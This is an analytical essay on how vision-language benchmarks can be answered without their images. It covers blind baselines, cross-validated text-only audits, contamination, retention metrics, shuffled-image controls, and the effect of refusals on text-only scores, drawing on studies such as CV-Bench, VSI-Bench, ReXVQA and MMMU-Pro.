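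Answer options can contain cues that people don't notice. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can identify inconsistencies in scientific papers, such as a figure that disagrees with the text. When the researchers withheld the paper and showed only the question and its options, written as sentences, models still scored up to 70.1%, while people scored 27.5%, close to chance. A human reviewer would therefore probably have approved these questions.

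Sometimes the mere fact that a question was asked hints at its answer. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests whether models report what an image shows when it contradicts common sense. Its annotators check every question that a model answered correctly without the image, to see whether the wording steers the model toward the unusual answer. According to the paper, models can answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks without any image, including lucky guesses.

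Text cues are much weaker in some benchmarks. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models that saw only the answer options reached 30.0% accuracy, where chance is 25%. With the text alone, models scored an average of 16 points above chance, compared with 45 to 55 points above chance on complete items. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the media and 6.6% without. Without the media, it passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, but most of those had two possible answers, so luck explains them.

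Regularities in a benchmark's answers are a third route, and the oldest examples are VQA's "tennis" and "2". Such patterns have returned in benchmarks that use templates to generate questions in bulk. CV-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about images, asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that involve them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that involve one. In VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms filmed on video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". A model can exploit these patterns without unusual knowledge, but it must have been exposed to questions of the same kind.

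The last route is contamination, which means that the items or their answers are in a model's training data. Huang and colleagues point out that benchmark builders often take questions from textbooks, educational websites and research papers, and that companies train models on the same sources. The radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, for example, takes its images from MedPix, a free online database of medical images and cases. Unlike the other three routes, contamination can spoil a perfectly written item, and it can affect one model and not another, depending on what data each was trained on and when.

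Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so the evidence is usually indirect. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro questions from two biomedical benchmarks without their images, and its accuracy rose when the prompt included the benchmark's name. They suggest that the model had seen the benchmark's style, and perhaps some of its test items, during training. This is plausible, but a name like MicroVQA also reveals that the missing images come from a microscope, which alone could help.

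### Training a model on the test

Running a benchmark without its images shows what a model can already answer from the text, but not how much it could learn to answer that way. To find out, Brown and colleagues advise benchmark builders to train a text-only model on the test itself before releasing the benchmark, and see how well it does. Researchers had earlier found a similar problem in text benchmarks, where classifiers could often label a pair of sentences correctly after reading only one of them.

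The audit works by cross-validation, which keeps the model from simply memorising answers:

1. Divide the items at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on four of the parts, using the questions, the options and the correct answers but no images.
3. Score that model on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, so that every item has a score from a model that never trained on it.

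For a multiple-choice item x, the bias score s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For an item with a numerical answer, the score gives partial credit for coming close. The result for the whole benchmark is the average over its N items:

audit score = (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(x_N)) / N

Some of that score comes from what the language model knew beforehand. To separate the two, the researchers also score the same model before any training, written s₀(x), and take the difference:

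Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

A high s(x) means a model can probably answer the item from the text, for whatever reason. A high Δs(x) means the item becomes answerable after the model has seen other items from the same test. The table gives the averages for Qwen2-7B, a small open language model, and the share of multiple-choice items that GPT-4o answered correctly without images. The GPT-4o figures aren't directly comparable with the others because they are plain accuracy.

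| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training on the other parts | Gain | GPT-4o, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| VSI-Bench, all items | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0% |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (validation set) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |
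| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

The two benchmarks with large gains, CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, are the ones that use templates. MMMU doesn't, and training on four fifths of its items hardly helped with the rest. Yet GPT-4o answered more than half of MMMU's multiple-choice items without the images, so the text must mainly help models that already know the subject. This fits another experiment in the paper, which compared three versions of the open model LLaVA-OneVision with language components of different sizes. In text-only tests, the versions with larger language components scored higher on MMMU, but size made no difference on VSI-Bench.

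MMStar is a control, because its builders chose items that require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about 25 without images on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which is the level of random guessing. After training, its score rose two and a half times as much on VSI-Bench as on MMStar. A designer who had run only the usual check, without training, would have concluded that neither benchmark's text gives the answers away.

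The exact gains are less certain than they look in the table. Repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains of 13 to 18 points. On MMMU, counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities turns the small loss into a gain of 5.4 points. Questions about the same room can also be in different parts, so the model may learn facts about a particular room rather than patterns in the benchmark. However, keeping each room's questions together only reduced the gain on VSI-Bench from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

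### What the audit picks up

A language model's bias score reveals little about which pattern produced it. Brown and colleagues therefore built a second version of the audit around a random forest, a method that combines many simple decision trees and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. The researchers give it a list of features for each item instead of free text, such as the objects in the question, the number of options, and how often each object was the answer in the training parts. It scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, where answering from the overall frequencies gives 34.0%, and 56.1% on CV-Bench, where chance level is 41.8%. When they kept each room's questions together, the VSI-Bench score fell to 38.8%, a larger drop than the language model's.

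An advantage of the random forest is that we can see which features it used. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the parts of the benchmark used for training, accounted for 97% of the total importance. The first version of the paper reports that dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model that has learned to answer 90 for dishwashers will nearly always be close. The average is a poor guide for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. For counting questions, the equivalent trick is to answer "2" every time.

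An audit like this can easily overstate how much the text gives away. If a feature depends on the correct answer to the item being tested, the forest will score well for a reason that no real model could exploit. The researchers excluded such features, and they describe a simple way to detect them, which is to shuffle the held-out items' answers and confirm that none of those items' features change.

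They also tested whether a model could learn the patterns without access to the test. They generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and used them to train LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model that accepts video.

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
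| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The score with video rose by 20.4 points, which a developer might well report as a large improvement in spatial understanding. But the text-only score rose by 18.8. The model may have learned to use the video on some of the items it could now also answer without it, so the table doesn't prove that only 1.6 points of the gain are visual. It does show that nearly all of a gain that size can come from learning what the answers tend to be. (Brown and colleagues also use the bias scores to remove items from the benchmark, which raises separate problems.)

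### Chest X-ray questions without the X-rays

Asadi and colleagues extended the same idea to ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 questions from the public training set with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The model they chose came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. Its explanations of its answers were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

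The human scores in that comparison come from only three radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. In *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. We can learn a good deal about the benchmark from these scores, but little about radiologists' skill.

The text may reveal so much because Pal and colleagues produced the questions from the written reports alone. GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points, then turned those into questions with three wrong options each. Radiology reports are full of stock phrases, and a language model that invents wrong options hundreds of thousands of times is likely to do it in recognisable ways. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the questions contain such traces of machine writing, but they don't isolate them.

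The original ReXVQA results may show the same effect. About 37% of the questions ask which finding is absent, and about 36% ask which is present. Eagle2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all scored between 83% and 86% on the absence questions but only between 51% and 62% on the presence questions. Some findings are missing from most chest X-rays, so a model that knows this can make a good guess without looking at the image. However, absence questions may also be easier to answer from the image.

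Pal and colleagues report that radiologists reviewed 100 of every 1,000 questions and, in a sample of 200, found only one that didn't match its X-ray. Those reviews could establish that the questions were accurate and clinically sensible, but not whether answering them required the X-ray.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), another chest X-ray study, found that the text gave away much less. Its yes/no questions are close to balanced, so answering "No" every time scores 52.0%. A text-only medical model with 27 billion parameters scored 55.3%, and the best multimodal model scored 68.8%. The two studies' results don't show which benchmark is sounder, because the model of Asadi and colleagues had trained on its benchmark's own questions and this text-only model had not.

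This difference in training matters for the audit too. A regularity that a model can learn is not one that every model has learned. Qwen2-7B performed at about the level of guessing on VSI-Bench until it trained on other items from the test, with their answers, which no model under evaluation should ever see. Brown and colleagues accordingly call their score a stress test of the benchmark and not a measure of any model's performance. The risk is greatest for models whose developers trained them on data from the same templates or on a public training set like ReXVQA's. (Why a model in training would settle for the text when it also has the image is a question about the model and not the benchmark.)

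A low score on a text-only audit doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. The score is only a lower bound on how well a model could do from the text alone, and a stronger model might score higher. A text-only audit also can't detect shortcuts in the images, such as a background that always appears with the same answer.

### What counts as a shortcut

A model might answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in a photograph it can't see. Some researchers would regard that as a flaw in the test, but it is arguably competence. The VQA researchers wanted questions that take common sense, such as "What sound does the pictured animal make?". They asked ten people about each of 10,000 questions, and for 47% of the questions, at least three of the ten said that common sense was necessary.

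The world also limits how much of this knowledge a designer can remove. When Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find, among 24 similar photographs, one that would change the answer to a question, the workers gave up on 22% of the questions. Some of those questions were about small objects that the other photographs didn't contain, but others were like the one about the banana. Knowing how often diseases occur makes radiologists better at their work, and Pal and colleagues defend the mix of findings in ReXVQA as a reflection of how common the conditions are in practice.

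Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as any pattern, "regardless of origin," that makes the image redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding. By this definition, knowing the usual height of a refrigerator is a shortcut, even though that knowledge is true and useful. The designer doesn't have to delete a question that has a shortcut, and can instead vary the answers, rewrite the question or accept the bias.

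The two positions are closer than they sound, and the VQA paper in effect held both. It called for questions that need common sense, but required that common sense alone not be enough to answer them. Its question about the animal's sound meets that condition, unlike the banana question, because a solver has to recognise the animal before knowledge about its sound is useful. Refrigerators are a harder case because a single photograph doesn't determine the size of anything in it, and people who estimate heights from photographs also rely on what they know about typical objects. But if every refrigerator in the benchmark is typical, a model that uses the image will give the same answers as one that ignores it. Including a few unusually small refrigerators would keep the knowledge useful without making it sufficient.

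The definition by effect is the right one for someone who reads a score as evidence of visual ability, because points a model could have earned without the image are no evidence that it can see, wherever they came from. The origin of a pattern matters for predicting how the model will do elsewhere. Knowing the usual height of a refrigerator will help it in a real kitchen, but a habit of answering "2" will not. In the audit, a designer who objects to both kinds of pattern can rank items by s(x), and one who objects only to the habits of the benchmark can rank them by Δs(x). Some patterns are hard to assign to one kind. In CV-Bench, bookcases are never the closer object, perhaps because they stand against walls, so the pattern may reflect real rooms as much as the test.

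## What the test without the image measures

Training a text-only model on a benchmark's own items reveals how much the text could give away. The more common control needs no training, and it measures how much the text gives away to one particular model. An evaluator runs the benchmark twice, the second time without the images:

1. Run the model on every item with its image and grade the answers.
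2. Send the same items again without the images, keeping the wording, the order of the options and the model's settings the same.
3. Grade the second set of answers by the same rules.
4. Compare the two scores, for the whole benchmark and for each type of question.

*ReXSonoVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about ultrasound videos, uses the test without the video as a baseline for measuring what the video adds. It also uses the test to find badly designed questions, flagging and revising any that a model can answer without the video.

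The second step is harder than it sounds. In the *Mirage* paper, Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting with images but at "medium" without them, because at "high" without an image it sometimes reasoned in loops until it hit the length limit. Accuracy was about the same on the datasets where they compared the two settings, so the change probably did little harm. But the looping shows that removing the image can change how a model reasons as well as what information it has.

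### Three ways to express the result

Let w be the accuracy with the image, t the text-only accuracy and c the chance level. Researchers report the comparison in three forms:

image gain = w − t

raw ratio = t / w

chance-corrected retention = (t − c) / (w − c)

Image gain is measured in percentage points. The raw ratio is the fraction of the original score that remains without the images. Chance-corrected retention is the same fraction after subtracting c, the score expected from random guessing, from both scores. It follows from the earlier estimate of how often a model has the answer without guessing, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the model's accuracy. Dividing the text-only estimate by the estimate with images cancels the 1 − c.

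GPT-5.1's results on MMMU-Pro show how much the choice matters. In the runs of Asadi and colleagues, it answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and it scored 76.0% with them. The image gain is 28.1 points and the raw ratio is 0.63. The third measure depends on the chance level:

at c = 10%: (47.9 − 10) / (76.0 − 10) = 0.57

at c = 25%: (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 0.45

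Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, which would make chance 25% and GPT-5.1's retention 0.45. But the released version has up to ten options and a chance level of about 12%, which gives a retention of 0.56. The 0.45 figure is right only if GPT-5.1 answered a shortened four-option version. Either way, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its above-chance accuracy without the image, and the raw ratio overstates this share.

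The raw ratio can also make very different benchmarks look alike. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on BLINK, a set of visual perception questions, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The raw ratios were 0.83 and 0.85. After correction for chance, they were 0.27 and 0.66. Rearranging the formulas shows why:

c / w = (raw ratio − corrected retention) / (1 − corrected retention)

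This gives 0.77 for BLINK and 0.56 for MathVerse. On BLINK, random guessing would have earned about three quarters of the model's score with images. Guessing works just as well without images, so the raw ratio counted all those points as retained.

The correction is unreliable when w is close to c, because the formula then divides by a very small number. If chance is 25% and a model scores 33% with images, a text-only score of 27% gives a retention of 0.25 and a score of 29% gives 0.50. On a few hundred items, a difference of two points is often noise. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, guards against small divisors. Its reference score is Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with 32 frames of each video, but where that score on long videos is hardly better than chance, it uses the model's score with 128 frames.

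Ye and colleagues set the chance level, c, at zero for open-ended questions, as most people would. But a model that answers "2" to every counting question will get some right, and with c at zero, those correct answers count as accuracy the model keeps without the image.

Image gain avoids the division, but it isn't comparable across benchmarks. Suppose a model can get the answer from the text on a share t of items and from the image on a share v, that the two are independent, and that it answers correctly when either route works. Then

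w = t + v − tv, so image gain = v × (1 − t)

If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions that need the image, adding the images raises its accuracy by 54 points on a benchmark where 10% of the questions can be answered from the text alone, but by only 30 points on one where half can, even though its ability to use images is the same on both. Asadi and colleagues recommend judging models by this increase instead of by accuracy. That is reasonable for comparing models on the same benchmark but misleading for comparing one model's results on two benchmarks.

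The image gain can also grow without better vision. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In one version of the training, they removed all the images. On new problems, the model improved from 17.5% to 31.2% with images and from 6.8% to 11.2% without. The image gain rose from 10.7 to 20.0 points, though the model had seen no diagrams in this training. It had presumably become better at reasoning from what it could already see, or at putting its answers in the required form.

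### How much leading models keep

Asadi and colleagues ran the control on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, four of the strongest models of late 2025. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three specialized ones that cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top. They also report that, for every combination of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added.

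These are raw ratios, so they include the points from guessing. This matters most for VQA-RAD, whose 430 questions are all yes/no. If the answers are balanced, random guessing scores 50%, and the images can add at most 50 points. The text-only score is then almost certain to be larger than the gain from the images.

The paper gives exact counts for three of the models on three of the benchmarks. The table adds the measures defined above, taking chance accuracy as 12% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two benchmarks, whose questions have five options.

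| Benchmark | Model | With images | Text only | Image gain | Raw ratio | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
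| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The average ratio here is 0.63 before correction and about 0.5 after it. In two rows, both for Gemini 3 Pro, the image gain is larger than the text-only accuracy, which contradicts the statement about every combination. The counts may come from a separate run, since the researchers report them in connection with B-Clean, their method for removing benchmark questions that models answer without images. The main finding still holds in a weaker form, because even the lowest of these text-only scores is 12 points above chance.

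Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. Its accuracy on MicroVQA is only 5.3 points higher than that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its image gain is twice as large. The newer model may use images much better, or it may be more likely to respond that it has no image, which would lower its text-only score without any change in its vision.

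Most of the prompts named the benchmark, which probably raised the text-only scores. The name alone makes Gemini 3 Pro more accurate when it answers without the images.

### Benchmarks with lower text-only scores

Text-only scores vary widely between benchmarks. In the *MMGist* audit, they averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU across five models from different companies. Most of these models were small versions, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a high text-only score doesn't require a flagship model.

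*KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on questions from Korean civil service, technical and other examinations. Without the images, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5-Mini from 21.3% to 9.8%. The scores with images match those for the benchmark's hard subset, 627 questions that three other models had all answered wrongly. The raw ratio is about 0.45 for both models, but it doesn't account for lucky guesses. About 82% of the questions in the full benchmark are multiple choice with one correct answer. If the hard subset has the same mix, and those questions have four or five options, random guessing would score 16% to 20%. Gemini 3 Flash without images would then be barely better than random guessing, with a corrected retention between 0 and 0.14.

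The researchers also read the 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini got right without images. In some, the text stated most of the conditions that determined the answer, and the image was supplementary. In others, general knowledge was enough to eliminate the wrong options, or the numbers in the options revealed the form of the answer. They conclude that some questions with images can be answered without them, even in a benchmark that depends on images overall.

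The lowest scores without images come from Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each one. Six open models with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters answered these and the original questions, with and without the images. Without the images, the models scored 1% to 9% on every type of question. On the original questions, they scored 5% to 9% without the images and 40% to 69% with them.

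Those original questions come partly from AI2D and ScienceQA, which other researchers found easy to answer from the text. So the text-only score depends on the procedure as well as the questions. Random guessing among four options would have scored 25%, which suggests that the models either wrote their answers freely or declined to answer. Another language model graded the answers against the reference, so a refusal counted as wrong. Singla and colleagues conclude that their benchmark has no sizable group of questions that can be solved from the text alone. Their evidence supports this for six fairly small models, but they didn't run the stronger commercial models without images because of the cost.

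In that study, the image gain averaged 44.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 16.1 for Phi-4 across the four new question types. Every model scored close to zero without images, so the gain nearly equals the accuracy with images and adds almost no information about which model depends more on vision.

*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, without the videos, the open model PLLaVA-34B scored 37.0% on the four-option benchmark VideoMME and some models passed 35% on LongVideoBench, which asks about long videos. Evaluators can also withhold only part of a video's information. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists three controls besides text-only input: a single frame, the frames in shuffled order, and a shortened part of the video.

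*RSVideo* (2026), a benchmark of remote-sensing videos, uses such controls to separate the gain from the content of the frames from the gain from their order. The researchers tested one model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained on similar questions. They changed only the input and kept the prompt, the order of the options and the program that extracts the answers the same. The model scored 23.5% from the text alone, 35.1% with shuffled frames and 36.6% with the full video, where chance is 20%. Of the 13.1 points that the video adds, 11.6 come from the content of the frames and only 1.5 from their order. The questions in a video benchmark can therefore be hard to answer from the text alone and still hardly test whether a model follows events over time.

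### Blank canvases and borrowed images

Evaluators can also replace the image, instead of leaving it out, with a blank or grey canvas, random noise, or the image from another item (the shuffled-image control).

| Control | What the model receives | What it can add to the score's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Text only | The model may notice that something is missing |
| Blank or grey canvas | Text and an empty picture | Input keeps its usual form, but the model may comment on the empty picture |
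| Random noise | Text and meaningless pixels | Input keeps its usual form, but the picture is unlike anything in normal use |
| Another item's image | Text and a realistic but wrong picture | The model may answer from false evidence |

Replacing the image with a grey canvas doesn't always give the same score as removing it. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, Ye and colleagues measured 9.0% with a grey canvas and 6.8% with no image. The model scored 17.5% with real images, so the raw ratio is 0.51 with the grey canvas and 0.39 with no image. After ordinary training with images, the two scores were closer, at 10.9% and 10.4%. A difference is unsurprising, because most vision-language models have seen far more questions with a picture than questions that mention a missing one. It is a reason to be cautious about comparing text-only scores from studies that removed the images in different ways.

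A wrong image can lower a model's score far more than a missing one. *EngIntervene* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,229 questions about engineering drawings, diagrams and equipment, divided into four tasks. The first is multiple choice with four options. The other three are open-ended, and an automatic grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. The shuffled-image control replaces each image with one from another question in the same task and branch of engineering, so the picture looks plausible. The table shows the averages for five open models.

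| Task | Correct image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify parts and functions (multiple choice) | 57.6% | 37.7% | 34.0% |
| Explain how the parts work together | 37.8% | 26.7% | 10.7% |
| Diagnose a fault in the design | 39.4% | 32.0% | 18.0% |
| Judge or propose a design change | 50.4% | 47.1% | 32.0% |

On the second task, the wrong image cut the score from 26.7% to 10.7%. The models described components and connections from that image that were irrelevant to the question, and the grading criteria penalise serious false statements. On the multiple-choice task, where a model can't lose points for a false description, the score with the wrong image was only 3.7 points lower than with no image. So part of the drop on the second task comes from how open answers are marked. Step-by-step marking may have had a similar effect on MathVerse.

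Wrong images also hurt some models more than others, and not in proportion to what the models gained from correct ones. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemma 4 31B scored 9.5 points higher with the correct images than with no images, and 20.0 points lower with wrong ones. Qwen3.8-27B gained 13.3 points and lost 6.9. It may have noticed more often that an image didn't fit the question, or relied less on the image when it didn't fit.

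A model's score without an image is a better estimate of how well it can do from the text alone than its score with another item's image. The score with the wrong image also depends on how readily the model relies on misleading images, so using it in the formula for image gain would exaggerate the benefit of the image. For the second task, the gain would be 27.1 points instead of 11.0.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

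Asadi and colleagues used the same prompts with and without images in their main runs. The MMMU-Pro prompt instructed the model to answer "based on the provided image(s)" and to select exactly one answer, even when no image was attached. The researchers then reran GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks with an added notice that the image had been removed. The notice asked the model to "take your best guess based on your knowledge" and to give its reason.

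Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. On the two medical and scientific benchmarks, it scored higher or about the same without the notice in every question category.

The result is odd because the notice takes away no information the model could have used. If anything, it should help, since a model with permission to guess has less reason to refuse. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When it treats an image as present, it constructs a plausible one from patterns in the question and the benchmark, and answers accordingly. When it has been told there is none, it reasons more cautiously from the stated facts. They add that this is an inference and that they haven't examined the model's internal workings.

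There are more ordinary explanations. The notice contradicts the rest of the prompt, which still refers to an image, and it asks for a written reason, which the original prompt doesn't. A fairer test would change these one at a time. The comparison also involves only one model.

Benchmark builders often find text-solvable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess, but this can miss some. They would catch more by also running the questions without mentioning the missing image, and counting a question as text-solvable if the model does reliably well on it under either prompt.

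### Refusals

Asadi and colleagues argue that a model without the image should decline to answer and ask for the image. Benchmarks rarely reward that. The KMMMU evaluation counts an empty answer as wrong. MMMU's original grading program replaces a missing answer with a random option, so a refusal scores a quarter of a point on average on a four-option question.

A refusal lowers the text-only score whether or not the model could have answered. If a model declines a fraction f of the items and refusals count as wrong, then

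measured text-only accuracy = (1 − f) × accuracy on the items it answers

A hypothetical model scores 70% with images on a four-option benchmark and would score 45% from the text alone if it always answered. Its image gain is 25 points and its corrected retention is (45 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 0.44. If the model declines 40% of the questions without the images, regardless of their difficulty, its measured text-only accuracy falls to 0.6 × 45%, or 27%. The image gain rises to 43 points and the retention falls to 0.04, though neither the benchmark nor the model's knowledge has changed. Counting each refusal as a random guess, as the MMMU program does, raises the text-only score to 37% and the retention to 0.27, which is still too low.

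Refusals make a benchmark look more dependent on its images than it is. They also make a model that refuses to answer without the image seem to rely on images more than one that guesses. A text-only score below chance can be a sign of refusals. They probably lowered GPT-5-Mini's score of 9.8% on the hard Korean questions. The choice of questions may also have lowered it, because the subset contains only questions that GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, got wrong, and related models may choose the same wrong options.

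Requiring an answer solves the problem of scoring refusals, and the instruction to select exactly one option partly enforces this. But it also encourages the model to behave as if an image were there, and describing absent images is a failure that deserves its own test. A more informative evaluation lets the model decline, then reports the share of refusals, the accuracy on the questions it answered, and the accuracy when it is required to choose.

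### What a high text-only score leaves open

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it is provided. In the first version of the triangle problem, the text gives all the lengths, so a model can work out the 5 cm from the words alone. If it also has the drawing, it might use it to check the position of D, or might ignore it. It answers 5 cm in all these cases, so its scores with and without the drawing are the same.

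The shuffled-image results are evidence that models can have a high text-only score and still use images when they are given. On the second engineering task, the models scored 26.7% without any image, about 70% of their score with the correct one. Giving them the wrong image instead of the correct one cut their score by more than half, which would not have happened if they had ignored the images and answered from the text.

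How much accuracy a model keeps without the images depends at least as much on the questions as on the model. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma 3, an open model, retained about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions from ViRL39K, a collection of training questions, when the images were missing. It retained none on questions that ask for the coordinates of a named point in a plot. Each of these questions is asked about two plots with different answers, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so it can't earn credit from the text alone. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't show that Gemma 3 relies on images more for one kind of question than for the other.

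In their discussion, Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim that models never use images, and that current benchmarks often can't distinguish real visual understanding from good inference without it. This is a weaker claim than saying that 70% to 80% of the models' performance is non-visual, which is an easy way to read their headline figure. GPT-5.1's text-only score of 48% on MMMU-Pro means that it didn't need the images to get those questions right, so those answers can't count as evidence that it sees. It could still have used the images on all of those questions when it was given them.

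A large image gain shows that the model does better with the picture, but the picture may contain a shortcut of its own. An image gain of zero doesn't mean that the image had no effect, because the model may have answered some questions correctly only with the image and an equal number only without it.

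## How the share of image-dependent questions changes the result

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on the share of image-dependent questions as well as on how well the model handles each kind of question. In one example below, the same model scores 88% on one mix of questions and 75% on another, though its ability on each kind is unchanged. The mix can also change which of two models scores higher.

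### Three shares that look alike

People who talk about a benchmark's share of image questions may mean any of three numbers.

| Share | What it counts | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Image share | Items that come with an image | Count them |
| Dependent share | Items that a solver can't answer reliably without the image | Ask experts to judge each item, or test solvers without the images |
| Only-with-image share | Items that one particular model gets right with the image and wrong without it | Run the model twice |

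The share of questions that depend on an image is never larger than the share that include one, and it is often much smaller. All 1,585 queries analysed in *MM-BRIGHT*, the benchmark for finding relevant documents, come with images. GPT-4o classed the images as essential in 33.0% of the queries, helpful in 58.1% and redundant in 8.8%. *MM-BRIGHT* adds the first two figures and concludes that images are important in about 90% of the queries. But it defines a helpful image as useful and not strictly necessary, so the image-dependent share is closer to a third. Every MMMU question has an image too, but Yue and colleagues found that text-only models can answer some of them.

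*SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of physics problems, reports accuracy for all three shares. It has 2,000 questions, from middle school to PhD qualifying exams, each with at least one diagram. Physics experts labelled 75% of them "vision-essential", meaning that the diagram holds information the solver needs, such as the layout of a circuit or the values on a plot. In the other 25%, labelled "vision-optional", the text contains all the key information and the diagram only illustrates it. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, so lucky guesses are rare. The table shows accuracy with the diagrams and with the text alone.

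| Model | Essential, with diagram | Essential, text only | Optional, with diagram | Optional, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 32.0% | 72.4% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 29.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.2% | 18.5% | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.9% | 12.3% | 53.8% | 23.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 32% of the "essential" questions without their diagrams. Some of these questions may be mislabelled, and a model that knows the standard textbook set-up may be able to infer what the diagram shows. The model may also have seen the questions in training, because they come from public textbooks and exams. The researchers tried to limit this by dropping questions on which GPT-4o's answers changed when it could search the web, but that wouldn't remove questions whose answers a model had memorised. If most of the 32% were answered from the wording,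 the share of questions that depend on their images is closer to half of the benchmark than to three quarters.

The only-with-image share is smaller still, but it can't be less than the image gain. With the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro gains 17.0 points on the essential questions, 3.8 on the optional ones, and 13.7 over the whole benchmark. The image share is therefore 100%, the dependent share is 75% by the experts' labels, and the only-with-image share for this model is at least 13.7%.

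Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show why the last two shares need separate names. Without the diagrams, it lost 30 points on questions whose text was supposed to be sufficient, about twice what it lost on questions where the diagram was essential. Xiang and colleagues suggest that even a redundant diagram helps a model picture the situation. The model may also have declined to answer when the text mentioned a figure it wasn't given. It scored 47.6% when a written caption replaced the diagram, which fits both explanations.

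### The total is a weighted average

Let s be the image share of a benchmark. Then

total = (1 − s) × score on text items + s × score on image items

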